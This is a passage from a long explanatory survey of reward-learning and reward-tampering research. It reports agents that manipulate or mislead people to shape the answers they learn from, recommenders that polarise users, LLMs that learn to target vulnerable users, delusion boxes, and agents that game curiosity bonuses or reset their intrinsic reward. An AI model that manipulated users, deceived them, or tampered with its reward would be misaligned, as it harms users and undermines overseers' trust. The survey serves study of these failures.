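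When the agent knows nothing about the answers, it asks the father because he is nearer. By the mother's standard, it earns 9.7 or 0.7 if the parents agree and −0.3 if they don't, for an average of 2.45. This result depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would score 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The agent that avoids asking is better evidence of a fault in the learning process, because it does badly by both parents' standards.

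### Treating the goal as a fixed fact

One remedy is direct learning, which treats the goal as a fixed but hidden fact and every answer as evidence about it. The robot assumes the owner already has a standard for the marks under the table and tries to score well by it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a common model of this kind, the assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function but only the person knows what it is.

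A direct learner has no reason to seek a biased answer if it understands the bias. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that the marks matter to the owner. In the evening, the owner is tired and says "leave them" nine times in ten if the marks don't matter and eight times in ten if they do. After hearing "leave them", the robot should lower its probability only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.45), or about 0.47, so it learns almost nothing by asking in the evening.

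Now suppose the designers told the robot that every answer is right nine times in ten. Hearing "leave them" then lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. If the robot has noticed that the tired owner says this 85% of the time, it can expect asking in the evening to lower the probability to 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.22 on average. Asking in the evening therefore shifts the robot's goal in a predictable direction, which makes the process riggable again. A robot that would rather not clean under tables has a reason to wait until evening to ask.

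The robot can't correct this mistake from experience, because it would have to compare the owner's answers with the owner's real standard, which it never observes. So its designers have to specify how people's answers depend on what they want, including when they are tired, flattered or frightened, even though the designers can't observe the real standard either.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge two further difficulties. First, designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them in the world. Second, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, since the ability to correct a reward function is one of the main reasons for learning it from people.

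### Using the answer that a default policy would have produced

The other remedy, counterfactual learning, doesn't require a theory of how people's answers relate to their hidden wishes. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that reward is. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. In counterfactual learning, it is told to maximise the reward someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

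The general method starts with any learning process, even a riggable one, and a default policy that the agent might have followed. For each possible world, it works out what the process would have concluded:

P(R | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history)

The new process is uninfluenceable because its result depends on the world and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. In the grid, the default policy was to walk east three times, which leads to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was the mother's answer.

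For the cleaning robot, the default might be to ask one plainly worded question at breakfast. The robot could ask again in the evening, but it would use the owner's tired reply only as evidence of what the owner would have said at breakfast. If the robot didn't ask at breakfast, it has to predict that answer, and it will learn a poor goal if its model of the owner is inaccurate.

The default policy also determines whose wishes count and when. Suppose the owner hears at noon that a crawling baby is coming to visit, and tells the robot that the marks under the table now matter. The breakfast answer would not have included this, so the robot has no reason to adopt the new standard and might ignore the request even if it understood it perfectly. If the default policy were to ask every hour, the robot would learn of the change, but it would also count the answer the owner gives when tired in the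 evening.

Designers can also try to cancel the benefit of manipulation by adjusting the rewards. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents methods that let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The later *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* includes an adjustment that makes any riggable process unriggable, but it can produce goals that nobody asked for. Suppose the child's default action makes banking certain, while another action makes the choice between the careers depend on a coin flip. If the child takes the second action and the result is banking, the adjusted goal is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The child would then lose reward for any success in medicine, even though nobody objected to that career.

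### Agents that press people for answers

Neither remedy removes the agent's motive to get information, which a causal diagram treats separately from the motive to bias that information. In the grid where the parents agree, the agent can expect a reward of 4.9 without asking and 5.2 if it asks the father, so it would still ask if disturbing him carried a penalty of up to 0.3. If success as a doctor also gave a reward of 10, the agent could expect 4.9 without asking and 9.7 after asking, so it would accept a penalty of up to 4.8.

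The agent thus has more reason to press people when it is unsure about something important. Designers could add a larger penalty for waking or pestering anyone, but the agent is also supposed to learn how much people mind this. An agent that doesn't know might ask many questions to find out.

An assistant may mislead a person to learn what she wants. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made its CPU. Both machines specialise in CPUs, so her choice would reveal only the less important preference. The assistant makes one of them look like a GPU machine and watches which she picks. Later, it uses what it learned to choose a machine for her.

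Suppose the manufacturer changes her reward by 1 point and the type of machine changes it by 10. The false description can reduce her reward on this job by at most 1 point. An assistant that had to guess the type would lose an average of 5 points on every later job, so the deception serves her interests even by her own reward function. The assistant misleads her about the choice because her honest reaction to a false choice is more informative than her honest reaction to the real one. It isn't trying to change her preferences.

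Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires either such interference or a person who gives up her immediate preference to send a signal. She might, for instance, pick the first machine to show that she generally likes GPUs, but this works only if she and the assistant have agreed on a code. They also prove that neither is needed if the two can exchange messages freely. For a single decision, the assistant should just ask, but questions take up her time when there are many decisions, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

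Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can form well-calibrated beliefs despite the interference. Few real users would know that policy, and for them the description of the second machine would be false.

### Trials that change what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that asking people about a preference can help form it. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference was weak. If the robot makes an undecided owner choose between two cleaning schedules, the owner may afterwards really prefer the one they picked. Direct learning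 does not account for this change, because it assumes that the owner already has a settled standard and that a question can at worst distort the report of it.

Systems that recommend articles or videos run trials like this constantly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender changes people's opinions to get more engagement, such as clicks. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both click on three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, so it can tell them apart only by recommending something else. But each new recommendation may also change their interests, which affects their later clicks and the system's reward.

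Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with the reward function because the program that counts clicks still works correctly. The recommender instead changes how the user, who is part of its environment, responds to its recommendations. A click on a political article still earns one point, but it may no longer show what the user would have wanted without the earlier recommendations.

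The researchers tested the idea in a simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They trained a Q-learning agent on five types of user and examined its policy over 10,000 episodes with each.

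For most of the first quarter of an episode, the agent showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, and used their responses to identify their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it collected its reward by showing left-wing articles to these users, who were now further to the left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, got articles they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user the agent had not encountered in training.

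Showing the strong-left user unpopular articles first can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from this user. Starting with eight right-wing articles would get only 0.8 clicks from those eight, but the total would be higher if this raised the click rate for the other 22 from 40% to more than about 51%. The agent first runs an experiment to find out what the user likes, then changes those preferences.

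The result shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit a polarising effect without being instructed to. It doesn't show how strongly real recommenders polarise people, because the researchers built the effect into their simulated users. The polarising strategy earned only slightly more reward than a simple policy that made random recommendations for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. Even so, the agent settled on the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

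Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that direct and counterfactual learning can't be applied to this problem. Both, as Everitt and colleagues describe them, assume that people's true preferences don't affect the states the agent encounters. A recommender's state is largely a record of clicks, which depend on those preferences, and without that record the agent would have nothing to learn from. Designers could instead build a model of each user's tastes at the start and reward the agent for the clicks this model predicts. The agent would gain nothing by changing the user, but it would also keep recommending little politics to a user who had become interested in it on their own.

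Language models can also learn which users to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative ways of getting approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately, so a designer who checked a few dozen conversations might well see nothing wrong.

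These users were simulated, but laboratory studies have also found measurable changes in real people's beliefs after they interact with AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report adds that training on user feedback could make such systems more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a possible long-term result called "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually moves its users towards commercially or politically useful preferences, then appears to serve them by satisfying those preferences.

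### Whether the signal should follow earlier or later preferences

Once a trial has changed what someone wants, designers have to decide whether the reward should measure the person's earlier or later preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant may have contributed to the change. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the original request.

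Their model treats the person's reward function as part of the state of the world, so an action can change it along with everything else. Designers can score any event by any of the reward functions the person might have. In the simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who initially rates this at −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the total is positive after three steps, so a system that maximises this total and plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him.

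Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
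| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
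| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must like the result at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Developers use roughly this kind of final reward when they ask people to read a language model's answers and then compare them. The model then benefits from any flattery or omission that changes the reader's mind before the rating. In Bob's case, final reward makes conversion optimal even if the system takes only one step, because Bob judges the conversion only after it has happened.

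Using Bob's initial preferences instead protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the system will keep him believing them and draw him back whenever he has doubts. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

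A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although once he is a poet he hates it and rates every step at −10. Natural-shifts reward, which resembles the counterfactual remedy, leads to the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

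Limiting how far ahead the system plans gives mixed results. A short horizon discourages influence that is rewarded only later, just as it discourages tests of the reward channel. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, and only a system that plans far enough ahead will take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

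ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits influence only if no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another. For Bob, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often happen in real life, where some influence is unavoidable and much of it is welcome. They propose limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs, and a test of reflective endorsement. The system passes the test if the person, looking back with their final preferences, would not much prefer any readily available alternative.

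On its own, the endorsement test has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. It can work only if the other limits are strict enough to stop the system from producing the endorsement. Someone has to choose the numbers for those limits, and a limit that stops Bob's conversion might also stop a good teacher.

Designers also need to know what has changed, because people may choose differently while still wanting the same thing. An owner who stops using bleach may have discovered that it damages the floor, and still want the floor just as clean. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the goal of someone who is still learning how to reach it, whereas most earlier work assumed that people's behaviour was fixed. People can also change how they report a preference. In experiments described in *Influencing Humans to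 Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught volunteers a fixed reward function, then tested whether extra information or training could make them compare pieces of behaviour more as a learning algorithm assumes they do. The researchers meant to change the volunteers' answers but not the goal behind them.

None of the eight objectives is right in every case, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single definition of optimal behaviour exists. But earlier preferences seem the better default when the agent's own trial caused the change, because otherwise the agent has a reason to steer preferences in ways that benefit it. If the owner relaxes their standard for the marks under the table only after the robot's late-evening question, the morning standard should count. The new standard should count if they raise it because a baby is coming to visit, since the robot didn't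 cause that change.

This rule is too strict for tutors and therapists, whose clients come to them to change. Clients can say beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept. The model used by Carroll and colleagues can't directly represent these wishes, though the paper suggests adding them, and Kanwal and Tran base their limits on them. The way someone asks for permission can also affect the client's answer, so it would be better if a person with no stake in the result asked before the system began learning from the client.

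## Agents rewarded for exploring

So far, the robot's reward has come from a counting program, an inspector or its owner. Designers often add a reward that the agent computes for itself, called an intrinsic reward. If the cleaning robot earned a point only when the whole office was spotless, it might wander for weeks without earning one. Its designers might therefore give it a small bonus for each new view of the office, or for each picture it failed to predict. This bonus gives the robot a reason to explore, but it also adds a second reward channel, made up of the robot's sensors, memory and predictions. The robot may be unable to reach a camera on the ceiling, but its actions always affect what it sees, remembers and predicts.

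### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could choose their own observations. In their model, an inner environment produces observations, which pass through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which turns the true observation into the one the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. A cloth over the lens is a crude delusion box that can only show black, whereas the box in the model can show any picture and any reward.

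The paper compares four idealised planners modelled on AIXI. They have already explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists, and they differ only in what they count as success.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which it receives as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r its average reward without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than p per step. Leaving it alone gives less than p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even if the agent could earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 if r is 0.6.

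The goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that payoff. It can program the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence has three observations and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once it gives the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

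The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. A box that always shows the same picture is much easier to predict than a real office, so this agent uses the box to block its view of the office.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the delusion box. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents it as an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards. It gives every possible world a prior probability, and its score improves as its observations rule out worlds and lower the total prior probability of those that remain. Suppose all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a total prior probability of 0.2, and the actual world has 0.001. The agent wrote the box's program, so watching the program's output can't rule out any world with a box, and the total stays at 0.2 or above. Observing the inner environment can bring the total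 down towards 0.001.

Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box, though it might try the box once to find out what it does. The robot described earlier, which wanted only reward, had a reason to test the cloth because it could then leave the cloth on. A knowledge-seeking robot might run the same test and then take the cloth off, because it can learn nothing more from a covered lens.

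Ring and Orseau argue informally and call their results "statements" rather than theorems. Their statement about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows which world it is in, though they expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly.

They also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so in a simple case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It only has to falsify its reward, so it can still watch for danger. The prediction-seeking agent has to falsify all of its observations, so it must choose between scoring well and being able to see threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to protect its code, but surviving is not enough to achieve its goal.

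Ring and Orseau's argument shows only that a knowledge-seeking agent won't deceive itself, which doesn't justify their suggestion that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. A knowledge-seeking robot would stop mopping once it understood the mop, and it might drop the owner's vase to see how it breaks. Designers usually want a task done, so they keep the task reward and add a bonus for exploring. The agent can still falsify the task reward.

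### Surprise and information

In Ring and Orseau's model, each possible world is a deterministic program, so anything the agent fails to predict rules out some worlds. In a world with randomness, an agent can fail to predict something and learn nothing from it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise instead of working out which world it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had addressed this problem in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by designing an agent that seeks information gain. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape.

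Prediction error measures how badly the agent predicted an observation. A common version is surprisal, −log₂ P(observation), which is 1 bit for the result of a fair coin toss and 0 for something the agent was certain would happen. Information gain measures how much the observation reduced the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. *AIXIjs* defines it as

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

where w is the agent's set of probabilities for the possible worlds, e is what it has just observed, and Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for two equally likely worlds and 0 for certainty.

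Suppose the robot finds a screen that lights up red or blue each time it presses a button. It thinks the screen is equally likely to be one that shows red half the time or one that shows red nine times in ten, so it expects red with probability 0.7. The first press has an expected surprisal of 0.88 bits but an expected information gain of only 0.15 bits. The other 0.73 bits are noise, which would remain even if the robot knew how often the screen shows red.

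If the screen is fair, the robot will be almost certain of this after a hundred presses. Each further press still brings 1 bit of surprisal but almost no information. Over a thousand presses, the robot collects about 1,000 bits of surprisal, while its total information gain can't exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with. Rewarding the robot for surprisal therefore gives it a reason to keep pressing for ever, whereas rewarding it for information gain soon gives it almost no reason to continue.

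Designers still use prediction error because it is much easier to compute than information gain. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that estimating information gain requires the agent to maintain probabilities for all the ways its environment might work. The usual methods for doing this require a lot of computation and are hard to apply to video games or robots with cameras.

### A screen with a remote control

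Researchers have known about this weakness since 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors directly as rewards, and the problem with noise soon became clear. The first remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its errors over time, since it can't get better at predicting noise. A later remedy was to have the agent predict only the features of the picture that its actions can affect. The agent then ignores a television that changes channels by itself, but not one it can control with a remote.

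Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built such a television. They had already trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, agents trained with their better method collected more game points than random play, although they never received those points as reward. When they trained both Pong players this way, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

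Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was 1 for reaching the last room. Agents without a curiosity bonus never reached it, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the last room reliably.

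Watching the television is closer to gaming the reward than to tampering with it, because the program that computes the prediction error works as designed. But the agent produces the noise itself by pressing a button. Before it found the remote control, high prediction error mostly indicated an unfamiliar room, but afterwards it could just mean that the agent had changed the channel.

In recent tests, noise still prevents agents with simple curiosity rewards from learning. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid in which half the cells show 200 new random binary digits at every visit, while the other half follow rules that an agent can learn. Even a perfect model has an average error of about 7.07 on the random cells. After 35,000 steps, an agent with an early form of Schmidhuber's curiosity reward had an error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, about the same as if it had guessed one half for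 every digit.

### Which rewards do lead to exploration

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns its display off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with random digits and colours, but the machine never reveals in advance whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, and it already knows the rule behind the display.

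Inspecting is the better way to explore because an inspector's records can replace a player's, but not the other way round. The inspector knows the display's rule, so it can generate the missing digits and colours with its own coin tosses. A player can't reconstruct the startup answer, because even after a thousand silent ticks the alarm might still ring on the next one. Any method of guessing the answer from silence must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of two cases, when the alarm never rings or when it rings late.

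Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general definition. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, some procedure can convert its records into records whose probabilities match the other policy's as closely as desired. The procedure may use random numbers, but it must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. A policy explores completely if it explores at least as well as every other policy.

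They then work out what an agent would do in the alarm example if it maximised each reward perfectly:

| What the agent earns reward for | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Observations it has rarely seen, over a fixed period of at least 64 steps | Play |
| Surprisal, with later rewards counting for less | Play |
| Empowerment, the ability to influence a later observation | Play |
| Information gain, over a fixed period or with later rewards counting for less | Inspect |

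Rewarding changes in belief doesn't always work either. Suppose an agent can either learn four hidden bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Its reward is the total absolute change in its probabilities for the 16 possible worlds. Learning everything at once changes the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Learning one bit at a time earns a reward of 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less. Rewarding information gain avoids this mistake, because the reward is 4 bits for learning all four and 3 bits for learning only three.

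The paper's first positive theorem covers information gain and a related reward based on squared changes in the agent's probabilities. More generally, it covers the gain in any continuous, strictly convex function of those probabilities, meaning roughly a function whose expected value rises whenever an observation may change the agent's beliefs. Under the following conditions, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher expected total:

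- the number of possible worlds is finite;
- the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations;
- the agent gives every possible world a prior probability above zero;
- the total counts all future gains equally, however late they come.

If complete exploration is possible, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that achieve it.

The alarm example fails the first condition because the delay can be any length. If all future gains count equally, every policy has the same expected information gain of 2 bits. A player either eventually hears the alarm or becomes increasingly certain that it will never ring, so on average its uncertainty disappears, even though no finite silence proves that the alarm will never ring.

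A further result extends the theorem to some infinite sets of worlds. The set must be compact, which roughly means that a sequence of worlds in it can't get closer and closer to a world outside it. The agent must again give every world a positive probability, and if its reward is information gain, its starting uncertainty must be finite. The set of worlds in the alarm example isn't compact. As the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which the promised alarm never comes, and the set doesn't include that world.

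The second theorem applies to any set of worlds, as long as the actions and observations are finite. It uses a list of test experiments long enough to approximate every finite experiment an agent could run. A policy's score is 1 minus a weighted average of the errors that result from using its records in place of each test, where every weight is positive. This score always rises when exploration strictly improves. But in one of the paper's examples, which has only two worlds, no algorithm can compute such a score accurately for every computable policy. In other worlds, complete exploration is impossible, for instance if a machine reveals whichever of two hidden bits the agent asks for first and then reveals nothing more.

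The theorems describe policies that maximise a reward exactly, and don't show that a learning algorithm will find such policies. They also assume that the agent updates its beliefs correctly from what it observes. Without that assumption, even information gain can be tampered with. The total information gain over a lifetime equals the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. An agent that could edit its own beliefs could therefore make itself certain of anything, true or false, and collect all the available reward in one step.

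### A limited reward and a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested an intrinsic reward with the same arithmetic and gave agents an action that collects all of it at once. The main task was DoorKey, in which an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving the task earns between 0.1 and 1, and quicker solutions earn more.

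The agent also has needs to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or changing the state of a door resets the corresponding need to 0. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, and it is negative if the drive rises. Picking up the key at the start lowers the drive from 0.75 to about 0.5, which gives a reward of about 0.25.

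In half of the main comparison, one of the agent's seven actions sets all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the reward function's inputs but not the function itself.

The agent can't earn unlimited reward by pressing this button. Over an episode of T steps, the intrinsic rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

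All the terms in between cancel. The final drive D_T can't be negative, so the total is at most 0.75, however often the agent presses. A press at the start earns the full 0.75. Each later press earns only as much as the drive has grown back since the previous one, and the agent has already lost that amount while its needs were growing. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less.

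An episode in which the agent never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. If the agent instead presses the button once and then takes a 17-step route to the goal, with each need growing by 1/160 per step, it earns about 1.69. The task reward is about 0.97 of this, and the intrinsic total is at least 0.71. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a solution worth more than 0.75 in every one. In the settings with the button, the best solutions found press it once or twice and still reach the goal. Pressing hardly helps an agent that plays well, since picking up the key and opening the door relieve its needs anyway. In a smaller version of the task, the button added only 0.012 to the best possible total at this growth rate.

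A perfect reward maximiser would therefore solve the task with or without the button. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps each. The runs covered two growth rates, with and without normalisation, a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience:

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button | Steps spent pressing |
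|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In all, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none, though Metoyer had expected about six to succeed.

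The agents with the button didn't press it constantly, and their behaviour as a whole stayed close to random. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed it on fewer than 14.3% of steps, the rate for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the maximum intrinsic reward, but less than half the total reward of the best solutions.

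The intrinsic reward was useful as long as agents couldn't reset it. With normalisation on and slow growth, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding the intrinsic reward raised this to 20, but when agents also had the button to reset that reward, only 1 run succeeded.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns it most of the 0.75. The agent then has little left to learn from the intrinsic reward except when to press. Because it gets relief constantly and reaches the goal very rarely, the signal from relief may outweigh the signal from the goal. Consistent with this, 79 of the 80 runs with the button reached the goal at least once, typically early in training. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. Most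 had found the goal by luck and never learned to return to it.

### Why a small charge restored the task

Metoyer next charged the agent for each press, using slow growth and normalisation:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In the smaller version of the task, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty per press exceeds about 0.0114. A penalty of 0.01 is just below this threshold, and 0.1 is well above it. The difference also matters to an agent that is still acting at random. After a press, the needs take about ten steps to grow back enough for another press to earn 0.01, and about 30 steps for it to earn 0.1. Random play goes at least ten steps without another press after about one press in five, but at least 30 steps after only one in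 a hundred. With a penalty of 0.1, almost every press after the first therefore loses reward immediately, which gives the learning algorithm a clear signal to make pressing rarer.

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing the button despite a penalty of 0.1 and that only about three of the 20 runs would solve the task. All 20 solved it, though more slowly than without the button, and in seven of them the agent still pressed the button at least once per episode on average. Penalizing tampering works only if designers know which action to penalize. In this experiment it was pressing a labelled button, but a robot might have many ways to affect its own memory.

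Agents also found a way to game the intrinsic reward without the button. Picking up the key relieves a need, so some agents kept dropping it and picking it up again. None did this persistently at the slow growth rate in the table, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew by 1/30 per step. At a still faster rate, agents that had learned this habit from the intrinsic reward lost between 1.27 and 1.54 of that reward per episode, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all stopped.

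Metoyer used one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. One untested setting encourages random behaviour, which matters because the failed agents behaved almost randomly. The experiments show that a limit on intrinsic reward is not enough to protect learning, but they do not show how often other algorithms would fail in the same way.

### A reward found by search

Having a computer search for a better intrinsic reward might avoid the problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried this with needs tied to four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or box. For each event, the search chose how much the need mattered, how far the event relieved it, and how quickly it grew back. Metoyer used two search methods, which took 1,560 training runs in total.

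The reward selected by the more sophisticated method helped agents learn both tasks used in the search and a task they had not seen. On the unseen task, agents averaged a 46% success rate over training, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward. A reward designed by hand around the right key and the right door did even better.

The search had never included a reset button. When Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the selected reward, all 20 runs solved the task without a button, but only 4 of 20 did with one. The button lowered average success over training from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved with the task reward alone. Near the end of training, agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, again well below the 14.3% of random play.

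Here too, pressing the button was a poor substitute for solving the task. The maximum intrinsic reward per episode was 0.640. Agents with the button collected 0.637 on average. Agents without it collected 0.592 and also learned to earn the task reward, which is close to 1 for a quick solution. Agents with the button therefore gained about 0.045 in intrinsic reward but lost most of the task reward.

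One early press can cause much of the harm. After a press, picking up the key or opening the door earns no intrinsic reward for the rest of the episode, because those needs are already at zero and, in the selected reward, only the need for new views grows back. An agent acting at random presses about once every seven steps, so it usually loses this guidance before it reaches the door. This would explain why the bonus stopped helping, but not why agents did worse than with no bonus at all. That may again be because frequent relief outweighed the rare task reward.

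Tampering can thus ruin learning even when the best policy would still solve the task and the agent tampers less often than it would by chance. A causal diagram would show that the button can affect the reward, but an analysis of what the best policy gains from pressing it would suggest little risk. Counting presses alone would also suggest that the agent avoids the button. The harm became clear only when Metoyer trained the same kind of agent without the button and compared how many runs solved the task.

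## Trained agents that exploited their sensors or scorers

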